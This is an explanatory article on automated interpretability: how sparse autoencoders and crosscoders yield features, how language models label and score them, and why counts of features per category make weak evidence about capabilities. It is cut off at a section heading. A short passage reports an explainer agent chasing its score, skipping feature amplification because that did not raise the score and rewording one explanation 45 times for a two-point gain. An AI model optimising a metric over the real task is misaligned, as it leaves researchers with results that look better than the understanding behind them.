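# Labeling and grouping learned features into human capability categories: how valid are the results?

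## From learned features to capability categories

Feature labeling is the practice of giving short, ordinary-language names to patterns inside a neural network. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers. Researchers use automatic methods to split a language model's internal activity into thousands or millions of components, called features. They name each feature after the text that activates it, sort the names into categories such as "safety", "coding" or "instruction following", and use the number of features in each category as evidence about the model. For example, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Google's Gemma-2 model this way and concluded that extra training with a method called SimPO had enhanced safety mechanisms by 32.8%.

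A category-level conclusion rests on how many features, or which ones, fall into a category. Getting from a model's raw activity to the percentage of features in each category takes many steps, and language models carry out most of them with little human checking. Category-level conclusions are appealing because a list of named features seems to show what changed inside a model, while a benchmark score shows only that one model beats another at a task.

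### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations, and a neuron corresponds to one position in such a list. Researchers usually can't interpret a model one neuron at a time, because most neurons don't stand for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. When it fires, an observer can't tell from its activation alone which of its triggers was present.

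The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works because most concepts are absent from most text, so only a few combinations are active at once and they rarely interfere.

Bricken and colleagues also found a second cause of mixed neurons, which operates even without crowding. Suppose a network has a single on-off neuron and encounters four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts the token after A perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training selects for lower loss, so it produces the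 mixed neuron.

### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

If concepts correspond to combinations of neurons, the combinations are the things to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for them. Researchers train it on a large model's activations, and it rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. The version that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained on Google's Gemma 3 models works as follows. Let x be the activations at one token, a list of n numbers. The encoder turns x into one score for each of M features, where M is much larger than n:

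$$z = W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}$$

The sparse code keeps a score only if it exceeds that feature's own learned threshold θ, and sets all the others to zero:

$$f_i = z_i \ \text{ if } z_i > \theta_i, \ \text{ otherwise } f_i = 0$$

The decoder then rebuilds the original activations from the few scores that remain:

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each learned direction d in the space of activations is a feature, and its score f at a given token is its activation there. Many papers call the feature a "latent", and some reserve "feature" for the concept that the direction supposedly captures. Training adjusts the weights to keep the rebuilt activations close to the real ones and most scores at zero. Other designs keep only the largest scores. *Qwen-Scope* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) keeps 50 or 100 at each token, out of dictionaries of roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer.

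Training minimizes a quantity with one term for accuracy and one for sparsity, so a direction that serves both will enter the dictionary whether or not it matches a human concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the recovery of any particular structure as a separate result that needs its own evidence. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they took the appearance of similar features in different models as a sign of something real.

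A crosscoder extends the method to two models at once. In the form that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced, the encoder reads the activations of both models and produces a single sparse code, from which two decoders rebuild the two models' activations separately. Every feature therefore has one activation but two directions, one per model. If a feature helps to rebuild only the second model's activations, its direction for the first model shrinks toward zero length. Researchers compare the two lengths on a scale from 0 to 1:

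$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{|d^{B}| - |d^{A}|}{\max(|d^{A}|, |d^{B}|)}\right)$$

A feature with length 0.05 in model A and 1.0 in model B scores 0.975. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) classify features that score 0.9 or higher as belonging only to model B, and those that score near 0.5 as shared, in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

Features specific to one model give someone comparing two models a short list to study. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and found between four and five thousand features specific to each. Some features on such a list may actually be shared. Minder and colleagues showed that the original training method can shrink a feature's direction in one model to zero even when the concept exists in both, and that a different sparsity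 rule largely avoids this error. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves separate blocks of the dictionary for each model's own features and for shared ones, which makes it better at finding features specific to one model. It applies the method to two models with different architectures, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

The features that distinguish one model from another are also often the hardest to label. Most of the model-specific features that Lindsey and colleagues found had no immediately clear interpretation, and Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to be more polysemantic than the rest.

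### Why language models do the labeling

Training gives each learned feature an index number but no name. Labeling a feature means examining the text that activates it and deciding what that text has in common, and dictionaries contain too many features for people to do this by hand. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical dictionary at 16,384 to 262,144 features and the typical manual inspection at around a hundred. Some dictionaries are much larger. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 16 million features trained on GPT-4, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues, 2026) describes dictionaries of up to 34 million features trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. The first Gemma Scope release from Google DeepMind (2024) contained more than 400 sparse autoencoders with over 30 million features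 in total.

A person labeling one feature per minute would need about seven working weeks for a dictionary of 16,384 features and about 280 working years for one of 34 million. A language model can do this work instead, and Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that writing the explanations costs $200 per million features.

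### One feature's path to a claim about a model

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model, model A, by training it further on a narrower set of examples, to produce model B. Researchers train a crosscoder on the pair and find 100 features specific to each model. One of model B's features is number 20,417.

The researchers run a few million tokens of text through both models and record where the feature fires. The passages on which it fires, called its activating examples, include "never mix bleach with ammonia", "unplug the toaster before cleaning" and "keep out of reach of children". The researchers give a few dozen of these to a language model, the explainer, which writes an explanation of the feature. The explanation is "warnings about physical danger in household instructions and product text". A second language model, the scorer, uses this explanation to predict which passages in a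 new set the feature fires on. Its predictions are accurate, so the researchers keep the explanation.

The pipeline then shortens the explanation to a label, "safety warnings". Next, it gives a language model this label and a taxonomy (a list of categories with their definitions), and the language model assigns the feature to "Safety". Once all 200 features have a category, the researchers count 12 under "Safety" for model A and 18 for model B. Because 18 is 50% more than 12, they state in the paper's abstract that fine-tuning strengthened the model's safety mechanisms by 50%.

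Feature 20,417 fires on toaster manuals, yet it ends up as part of the evidence that a chatbot has become safer. The label omits the words about households and products, so it no longer distinguishes text that mentions a danger from a model that declines to help cause one. The count leaves out how often and how strongly the feature fires. Only the final sentence introduces "mechanisms" and "strengthened", and no earlier step measured either.

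### The six premises

The claim about model B follows from the activations only if six conditions hold. Each example below violates only one of them.

1. The features are stable units. Suppose the researchers train the crosscoder again from a different random start. The new dictionary cuts up the same activity differently, perhaps by splitting one concept over several features where the old one had a single feature, and "Safety" now has 14 features for model A and 13 for model B. Every label was correct both times. The 50% increase came from one training run.

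2. Each explanation is true of its feature. Suppose that six of model B's 18 explanations fit only the strongest activations, and that at ordinary strength those features fire on any instruction at all, including "preheat the oven". Without them the score is 12 to 12. The worry has a well-known real case in the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature of Claude 3 Sonnet. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of critical notes, objects that the feature has nothing to do with the bridge most of the time it is active.

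3. Labels and features match closely enough that counting one amounts to counting the other. Suppose six of the 18 features all carry the label "safety warnings" and all fire on the same warnings, one at the verb, another at the full stop, and so on. The label is accurate for every one of them. Yet model B has 13 distinct safety concepts to model A's 12, and the headline shrinks from 50% to 8%.

4. Another labeler would say the same. A labeler is any person or model that assigns a label or category. Suppose a second language model reads the same examples, calls six of model B's features "consumer advice" and files them under "General knowledge". Both readings are defensible. The choice of labeler has decided the result.

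5. The categories have clear definitions and fit the features. Suppose all labelers agree, because the taxonomy defines "Safety" as anything to do with harm. The category then takes in both household hazards and refusals of dangerous requests. Model A's 12 features all concern refusals, and so do 12 of model B's, with six about toasters and bleach on top. A taxonomy with two categories would have shown no change in refusals.

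6. The number of features in a category tells us about a capability. Suppose model B really does have six more features for harmful requests, and testers then find that it complies with such requests more often than model A. Nothing contradictory has happened. A feature can register a topic without affecting the reply, and one strong feature in model A may do the work of seven in model B.

The last premise often goes unstated. For example, the Qwen Team describe each active feature as interpretable as a "micro-capability", a term that implies a feature is an ability. A category can also contain many features for reasons other than the model's ability. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, mapped 16,384 features of a Gemma model and found that a large share were devoted to programming, which they attributed to the likely composition of the training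 data. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that testing whether a description fits a feature is different from testing whether the model uses that feature in its computation, and that success on one test does not imply success on the other.

Some errors do less damage than these examples suggest because the conclusion compares two models. If the labeler misses a third of the safety features in both models, the counts fall to 8 and 12, and the increase is still 50%. If it wrongly adds ten features to each, the counts become 22 and 28, and the increase is understated at 27%. Errors are more serious when they affect one model more than the other, which can easily happen. For example, a labeler that mistakes product warnings for safety behavior will make more errors on whichever model has more product-warning features, and with counts this small, six such mistakes would account for the entire increase.

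More modest claims also need fewer premises. To say that model B has a feature that fires on household warnings, a researcher needs a true explanation of one feature, without a count or taxonomy.

### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory distinguishes reliability from validity, which helps to sort out what different checks can show. A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it captures what its users take it to measure. A kitchen scale that always reads 200 grams too high is reliable, even though every weight it gives is wrong.

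Consistent labels are not necessarily correct, because whatever causes an error can be present at every repetition. A language model with its randomness switched off will normally put feature 20,417 under "Safety" every time, whether or not it belongs there. Switching to a different language model is a harder test, but two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake, such as associating the word "warning" with AI safety. Because learned features have no known correct labels, Kim and colleagues use agreement among several explainers as a stand-in for reliability. They acknowledge that this agreement may reflect shared biases, and they add separate scoring methods as a second check. The same limit applies to the dictionary of features. A feature that appears in every training run is stable, but Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that its recurrence does not validate any interpretation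 of it.

Reliability still matters, because a procedure that gives 18 features in one run and 11 in the next can't precisely measure a fixed property of the model. Researchers can test reliability without knowing what any feature means, by retraining the dictionary to test the first premise and changing the labeler to test the fourth. The other four premises concern validity. Testing them requires evidence from outside the labeling process, such as text that activates a feature when its explanation predicts no activation, or a record of how the two models respond to dangerous requests.

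## How explanations are written and scored

An explanation is a claim about when a feature fires, so new text can show it to be false. In automatic pipelines, an explainer writes the explanation and a scorer tests it. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced this method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), where GPT-4 explained the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and gave GPT-4 the 20 on which a neuron fired most strongly. Most of the explanations scored poorly. OpenAI's announcement, which has the same title as the 2023 paper, reported scores of at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300.

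### The standard pipeline

Paulo and colleagues adapted the method to sparse autoencoders and published the code as a library called Delphi, now the usual starting point. A run begins by passing 10 million tokens of web text through the model, 256 tokens at a time, and recording where each feature fires. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 30% of the features in a typical layer fired no more than 200 times in this sample, and 15% never fired. On text closer to the autoencoder's training data, those shares fell to 15% and 1%, so the choice of text affects which features get an explanation. A category of features that fire on unusual material, such as requests for help with poisons, could lose members because the sample contained little such material.

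For each feature, the pipeline then picks 40 passages of 32 tokens. Bills and colleagues used only the passages that activated the feature most strongly, but Paulo and colleagues recommend sampling across all activation strengths. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), which uses the same pipeline, takes four passages from each of ten bands of activation strength.

The choice of examples shown to the explainer can change the explanation. One Gemma feature fires on words containing "buff". Given only the strongest examples, the explainer described the feature as being about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, as in chemistry, computing or border disputes. Given examples of all strengths, it added enthusiasts ("buffs") and the television character Buffy. The wider explanation scored 93% on a test called detection, defined below, and the narrower one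 74%. For another feature, the strongest examples led to the better explanation. They were plainly about food, and an explanation saying so scored 89%, while the mixed sample led to a vague sentence about prepositions and articles that scored 54%, barely better than guessing. Over a test set of more than 500 features, explanations drawn only from the strongest examples scored lower on average.

Before showing the passages to the explainer, the pipeline puts double angle brackets around the tokens on which the feature fires and lists their activations underneath. For example, in "he was over the moon to find", the brackets enclose "over the moon", with activations of 5, 6 and 9. The prompt's instructions are to describe briefly what the marked text has in common, ignore uninformative examples, and not list several possible interpretations. The last instruction keeps explanations readable but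 suits polysemantic features poorly. If half the passages concern toasters and half concern border disputes, the explainer has to find a phrase that covers both or ignore one half. Asking the explainer to reason step by step made no significant difference to the scores and took considerably more compute.

### Explanations from a feature's effects

The standard pipeline describes a feature by the input text that triggers it, but the feature's effect on the model's output may have little to do with that text. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a feature that fires on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they amplified it, the model's output shifted toward war. Together, the triggering text and the effect on the output suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war"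 and "bidding war", which neither would reveal alone.

They proposed two ways to describe the output side. The cheaper one, VocabProj, takes the feature's direction d and multiplies it by the model's unembedding matrix, which turns internal activations into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary:

$$w = W_U \,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d)$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before this step. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest values in w and the 50 with the lowest, and describes what the feature promotes. This needs only one matrix multiplication, but it ignores how the layers in between would change the direction. The other method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random prompts with the feature forced to a high activation, averages the change in each token's logit, and gives the explainer the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose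 logits fell most.

Counts of features by category can depend on whether the explanations are based on inputs or outputs. The imaginary feature 20,417 fires on household warnings, so an input-based explanation puts it under "Safety". If amplifying it made the model produce the names of kitchen appliances, an output-based explanation would put it in a different category. Such differences seem to be common. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined features of Google's Gemma 2 2B for which they had reliable explanations of both the input and output sides, and found that the two sides differed in meaning for 70.7% of them.

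### Agents that test their explanations

A person studying a feature would normally form a guess, write sentences to test it, and revise it. Several recent systems automate this process. In *SAGE* (2025), an explainer model proposes several explanations, a designer model writes text to test them, an analyzer model reads the resulting activations, and a reviewer model accepts, rejects or refines each explanation. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) maintains competing explanations and tests each with 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched texts that should not.

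Parkhamchuk and Payne, in the fall 2025 cohort of the SPAR research program, built an agent on top of Delphi. The agent can sample a feature's weaker activations, amplify the feature while the model writes, and construct sentences meant to disprove its current explanation. One feature seemed to be about the word "video", but it did not activate on the agent's sentences about music videos. The agent concluded that the feature was actually about recorded evidence.

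DAFI, an agent developed by Liu and colleagues, explains a feature's input, its output, and how the two are related. It revises any part that fails its test, for up to ten rounds. Instead of scanning a large body of text, it can insert every vocabulary token in turn into a short template such as "The …" and check which ones activate the feature. This suits a researcher studying a handful of features, since scanning millions of tokens is worthwhile only when the same scan is used for thousands of features.

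### Explaining from the model's internals

Two methods from 2026 dispense with activating examples when they explain. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train a language model to put a feature's direction into words. The model receives a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation, and at one layer the researchers add the direction to the activations h of several tokens in that prompt:

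$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

n̄ is the average length of the activations at those tokens, so α (0.2 by default) sets the strength of the addition relative to those activations. The layers above the injection point then learn to produce the explanation. Meng and colleagues trained the model on up to 48,000 pairs of features and explanations from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts millions of them, after another language model had filtered out the weak ones.

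They measured success by reference agreement, the share of unseen features for which a language-model judge finds that the new explanation agrees with Neuronpedia's. Their best model, based on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, reached 52.3% on features that met the standard for training and 56.1% on a sample that met a stricter one. It reached 80.5% on strictly filtered features from the low-numbered end of the dictionary, which the autoencoder's training method prioritizes. The same model scored only 1% to 3% without training, so training clearly taught it something about directions. Agreement was much lower in late layers and in smaller models.

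The reference explanations come from activating examples, as Meng and colleagues point out, so agreement with them doesn't establish that an explanation is correct. An explanation can also differ from the reference without being wrong. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer describes it as "forever", which was the token with the highest activation in every example Meng and colleagues inspected. The practical gain is in scale, because the trained model can explain a new dictionary for the same layer without another scan of text. On one such dictionary, a quarter of the size, it scored between 56% and 66%.

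Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, at Anthropic, gave up on separate features altogether. The method in their *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) explains the whole list of activations h at one token. One language model, the verbalizer, turns h into a few paragraphs of text z. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover h. Training rewards both for a small reconstruction error, and the quality measure is the fraction of variance explained:

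$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{E\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2}{E\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

AR(z) is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. After preliminary training on summaries of text, the models started at 0.3 to 0.4 and ended at 0.6 to 0.8.

The objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, since two models could in principle use a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such a code, because paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly. False claims were a bigger problem. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. It got broad themes right more often than details, and its rate of false claims stayed roughly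 flat during training while reconstruction improved. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so the measure is a poor guide to whether any single statement is true.

The explanations can still provide leads. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, the explanations suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then found training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. But each explanation describes one moment in one text, and the method has no fixed set of units to sort and count, so it can't directly replace labels in a category-level comparison.

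### What the scores measure

Researchers have proposed about a dozen ways to score an explanation, and they test different things. The table lists the main ones, with the question each is meant to answer and the result expected from guessing.

| Score | Question | Guessing gives |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Does the explanation let a reader predict how strongly the feature fires on each token? | 0 |
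| Detection | Does it let a reader pick out the passages on which the feature fires? | 50% |
| Fuzzing | Does it let a reader tell which tokens in a passage activate the feature? | 50% |
| Surprisal | Does it make activating text easier to predict? | 0.5 |
| Embedding | Is it closer in meaning to activating text than to other text? | 0.5 |
| Intruder detection | Do the activating passages have something recognizable in common? | 20% |
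| Clarity | Does text written to fit the explanation activate the feature? | near 0 |
| Responsiveness | In natural text, does the feature fire more strongly where the concept is present? | near 0 |
| Purity | Do the feature's strong activations occur only where the concept is present? | share of concept texts in the sample |
| Faithfulness | Does changing the feature's activation make the model write about the concept? | near 0 |
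| Intervention | Does the model's output under amplification point to the explanation? | 0 |

**Simulation** comes from Bills and colleagues. The scorer reads the explanation and predicts an activation s for every token t of a text. The score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the true activations a:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})(a_t-\bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})^2\,\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}}$$

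Correlation ignores scale, so a scorer that always predicts half the true activation still gets a 1. Features are inactive on most text, so a random sample might contain no activations. Researchers therefore usually mix random texts with some that activate the feature most strongly.

Bills and colleagues considered a different score better. It replaces the neuron's activations inside the model with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's predictions change, relative to the change from replacing them with the neuron's average. A score of 1 means the simulation is as good as the real neuron, and 0 means it is no better than the average. They mostly used the correlation because it required much less computation. Even the correlation is computationally heavy by current standards, using about 105,000 input tokens to score one feature on 100 texts.

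**Detection** needs about 17,000. The scorer reads the explanation and five shuffled passages, and answers yes or no for each: does the feature fire anywhere in it? When the numbers of activating and other passages differ, the fair measure is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating passages accepted}}{\text{all activating passages}} + \frac{\text{other passages rejected}}{\text{all other passages}}\right)$$

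The research group EleutherAI described an early version of the pipeline in a July 2024 blog post. Each feature had 50 activating passages and 20 non-activating ones, so a scorer that labeled every passage as activating would have been right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would have been 50%.

**Fuzzing** applies the same measure to tokens. Every passage contains marked tokens, and the scorer judges whether the marks are in the right place. EleutherAI used 70 activating passages per feature, marking the correct tokens in 50 and randomly chosen wrong ones in 20.

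These three scores can differ sharply for the same explanation. A Gemma feature with the explanation "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing only required the scorer to identify whether the marked text was a link, while simulation required it to predict which parts of the link would activate the feature. Another explanation, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection because it fit the right words but also too many other sentences.

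### A worked example

EleutherAI's post discusses a feature that fires on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Suppose a pipeline produces two candidate explanations, a broad one ("the word 'stop'") and a narrow one ("the word 'stop' after 'don't'"), and the scorer applies each literally. The detection test uses ten texts that activate the feature, six with "don't stop" and four with "won't stop", and ten that don't. Of the ten that don't, three contain "stop" in another context ("bus stop", "stop the car", "pit stop") and seven don't contain the word.

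With the broad explanation, the scorer accepts all ten activating texts. It wrongly accepts three of the others and rejects seven:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{10}{10}+\frac{7}{10}\right) = 85\%$$

With the narrow explanation, it accepts only the six texts with "don't stop" and rejects all ten of the others:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{6}{10}+\frac{10}{10}\right) = 80\%$$

So the broad explanation scores higher only because of the texts that happened to be in the test. The next table gives the scores when different numbers of the ten silent texts contain "stop".

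| Explanation | None contain "stop" | Three do | All ten do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 100% | 85% | 50% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Standard detection randomly samples the texts that don't activate the feature. Few of these texts contain any particular word, so real tests resemble the first column, where the broad explanation ties with the correct one. Fuzzing would not distinguish the two explanations either, because the wrongly marked tokens would almost never be the word "stop".

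Liu and colleagues test each explanation on texts written by a language model. Some of the texts should activate the feature according to the explanation, and others fall just outside its scope and should not. The input score is the harmonic mean of Act, the share of the first group that activates the feature, and Bnd, the share of the second group that doesn't.

$$S_{in} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Act}\cdot\mathrm{Bnd}}{\mathrm{Act}+\mathrm{Bnd}}$$

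A model asked to write ten texts with the word "stop" might include "don't stop" in only one. The feature would activate only on that text, so Act would be 0.1. It would not activate on the model's near misses, which use words such as "halt" and "pause", so Bnd would be 1. The input score would then be 0.18, even though the same explanation got 100% on detection with random text.

### Scores without a scorer's verdict

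Paulo and colleagues devised two scores that replace the scorer's yes or no with a number. Both use that number to rank activating and other texts, and both report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen activating text ranks above a randomly chosen silent one. For **surprisal**, the number is how much more probable a text x becomes to a language model when the explanation z precedes it, compared with a dummy explanation z₀ ("Various unrelated sentences"):

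$$V(x) = \log p(x\mid z) - \log p(x\mid z_0)$$

**Embedding** scoring uses a small model to convert the explanation and each text into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then bases the score on the cosine similarity between them. It is by far the cheapest method, at about $50 per 100,000 features, but it is not very sensitive to individual tokens. When people rated how well 81 explanations fitted their texts, their ratings correlated weakly with surprisal and embedding scores (rank correlations of 0.34 and 0.32) and more strongly with fuzzing, simulation and detection scores (0.69, 0.60 and 0.59).

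A low score on any of these tests may mean that the explanation is bad or that the feature has no simple meaning. **Intruder detection** removes the first possibility by leaving out the explanation. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), a person or a language model sees five passages, four of which activate the feature at similar strength, and has to find the one that doesn't. People succeeded 65% of the time on average over 56 features of a small model, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest activations. About a third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. A good result means that someone can see what the passages share, but it doesn't show that a pipeline has described it correctly, so a paper that reports intruder scores still needs another test for its labels.

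### FADE's four measures

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) designed *FADE* to show where a feature and its description don't match. Detection measures how well the explanation predicts when the feature activates, while three of FADE's measures assess how well the feature's activations indicate the concept named in the explanation.

**Clarity** starts with a language model that writes texts about the concept. The feature's activations on these texts form the set A_c, and its activations on random natural texts form A_n. The measure depends on how often a member of the first set exceeds a member of the second:

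$$G = \left|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right|$$

If the concept is unrelated to the feature, the probability is about one half and G is about 0. If every text about the concept activates the feature more strongly than every random text does, G is 1. Because of the absolute value, G is also 1 if the concept reliably suppresses the feature.

**Responsiveness** applies the same formula to natural text only. The researchers sample texts from the feature's strongest activations and from lower levels, and a language model rates the concept as absent, partly present or clearly present in each text. They discard the texts rated partly present and compare the other two groups.

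**Purity** takes the same rated texts and asks what else activates the feature. It is the average precision of a list that ranks the texts from strongest activation to weakest:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

At each cutoff j, the precision p is the share of the first j texts that contain the concept, and the recall r is the share of all concept texts that are among those first j. Suppose the sample has three concept texts, ranked first, second and fourth. The precision at those places is 1, 1 and 3/4, which averages to 0.92. A polysemantic feature scores low because texts that match its other meanings also rank near the top.

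**Faithfulness** concerns the output. The researchers have the model continue random texts while they multiply the feature's activation by various factors, and a language model judges how many continuations express the concept. If R₀ is the share with the feature set to zero and R_max the highest share at any factor, then

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

A rise from 10% of continuations to 40% gives a score of 0.33. Because the formula uses the best of several factors, chance alone can push the score slightly above zero.

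One of their examples shows why separate measures help. A feature fires on the idiom "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt", so anyone who read only the description would categorize the feature under fashion. Responsiveness and purity are both high because the texts that activate the feature do contain the word "belt". Clarity is low because a model told to write about belts produces sentences about clothing, which don't activate the feature.

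### Scores based on intervention

Two other tests ask what an explanation reveals about the model's output. In **intervention scoring**, by Paulo and colleagues, the model writes one set of texts normally and another with the feature amplified. The score is the average gain in the probability that a scorer model assigns to the explanation z after reading the amplified text:

$$S = E\left[\log p(z \mid \text{amplified text})\right] - E\left[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

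Comparisons are fair only between interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount, because a strong enough intervention can make any model repeat one word, and that effect would be easy to explain. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than features with high ones. One feature with a low fuzzing score makes the model write words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern.

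Gur-Arieh and colleagues test descriptions with a multiple-choice question. A judge model reads a description and three sets of texts, one generated with the described feature amplified and two with random other features amplified, and picks the set that matches. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. For autoencoder features from the main pathway between the layers of Gemma 2 2B, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with descriptions based on activating examples, 57% with VocabProj descriptions and 55% with TokenChange descriptions. On a test of how well descriptions capture what activates a feature, the order reversed.

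### Whether newer explainers score better

Newer methods of writing explanations score better when the test covers something that older methods ignored. Gur-Arieh and colleagues got the best results on both their tests by combining activating examples with output effects, and for Gemma 2 the combinations beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points. Using a stronger explainer model in the standard pipeline has helped less. Bills and colleagues found that scores rose with the size of the explainer, but Paulo and colleagues saw little difference between Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet on fuzzing and detection, and both scored close to a human explainer.

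DAFI has the largest reported gains. On 100 features, its input score was 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, and it scored 66.7% on a test of output effects, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. The comparison somewhat favors DAFI, which revises its explanations in response to the same scores used to compare the methods, while TokenChange gets one attempt. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, had a slightly higher input score (94.0%, on a smaller set of 25 features) when it had no spending limit, but it used about 17 times as many tokens. Comparing scores across papers is riskier still, because pipeline choices dominate the variance in scores, according to the subtitle of *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026).

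Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to fix faults in Delphi's explanations, but it showed no gain on the standard scores. They first read Delphi's explanations of 50 features and judged 19 inadequate: seven were too broad or too narrow, seven missed that the feature was about the output, two were factually wrong, and three were hard to read. After building the agent, they scored it on 27 features alongside Delphi and a group of human interpretability researchers, who could test prompts and amplify features themselves.

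| Explainer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The study's summary compares the humans' 58% with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. This overstates the gap because the human figure is for detection alone, while the other two are averages. When all three are averaged the same way, the humans score 14 to 16 points lower.

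The experts had better tools, so they probably didn't understand the features less well, and the individual cases support this. For a feature that Delphi described as "The phrase 'so far'", the human explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date". Delphi's version scored 97.5% on detection and the human one 59%, even though a scorer that applied the human explanation literally would accept every text that Delphi's version accepts. Unless many of the texts that didn't activate the feature contained "thus far" or "to date", most of the difference must come from the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, failing to use the longer description properly. Parkhamchuk and Payne took a similar view. They thought the experts' explanations were harder to apply because they included the qualifications needed to cover weaker activations too. The study covered only 27 features and used a single small model as scorer,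 so it can't show how general the problem is.

The agent adapted to the test. It rarely used its tool for amplifying features, since findings about the output didn't raise its score, and it spent 45 attempts rewording its explanation of one feature for a gain of two points. It cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, or roughly $6,400 to $28,000 for a dictionary of 16,384 features. At the rate Paulo and colleagues estimated, writing explanations for the same dictionary would cost about $3. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi.

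## What a high explanation score shows

A high score shows that a scorer sorted one particular set of test items correctly. It does not by itself show that the explanation is true of the feature, or that the feature reveals something the model has learned, though researchers often draw both conclusions. For example, Delphi's explanations score well on detection, but Parkhamchuk and Payne judged more than a third of those they read to be inadequate.

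### Broad explanations

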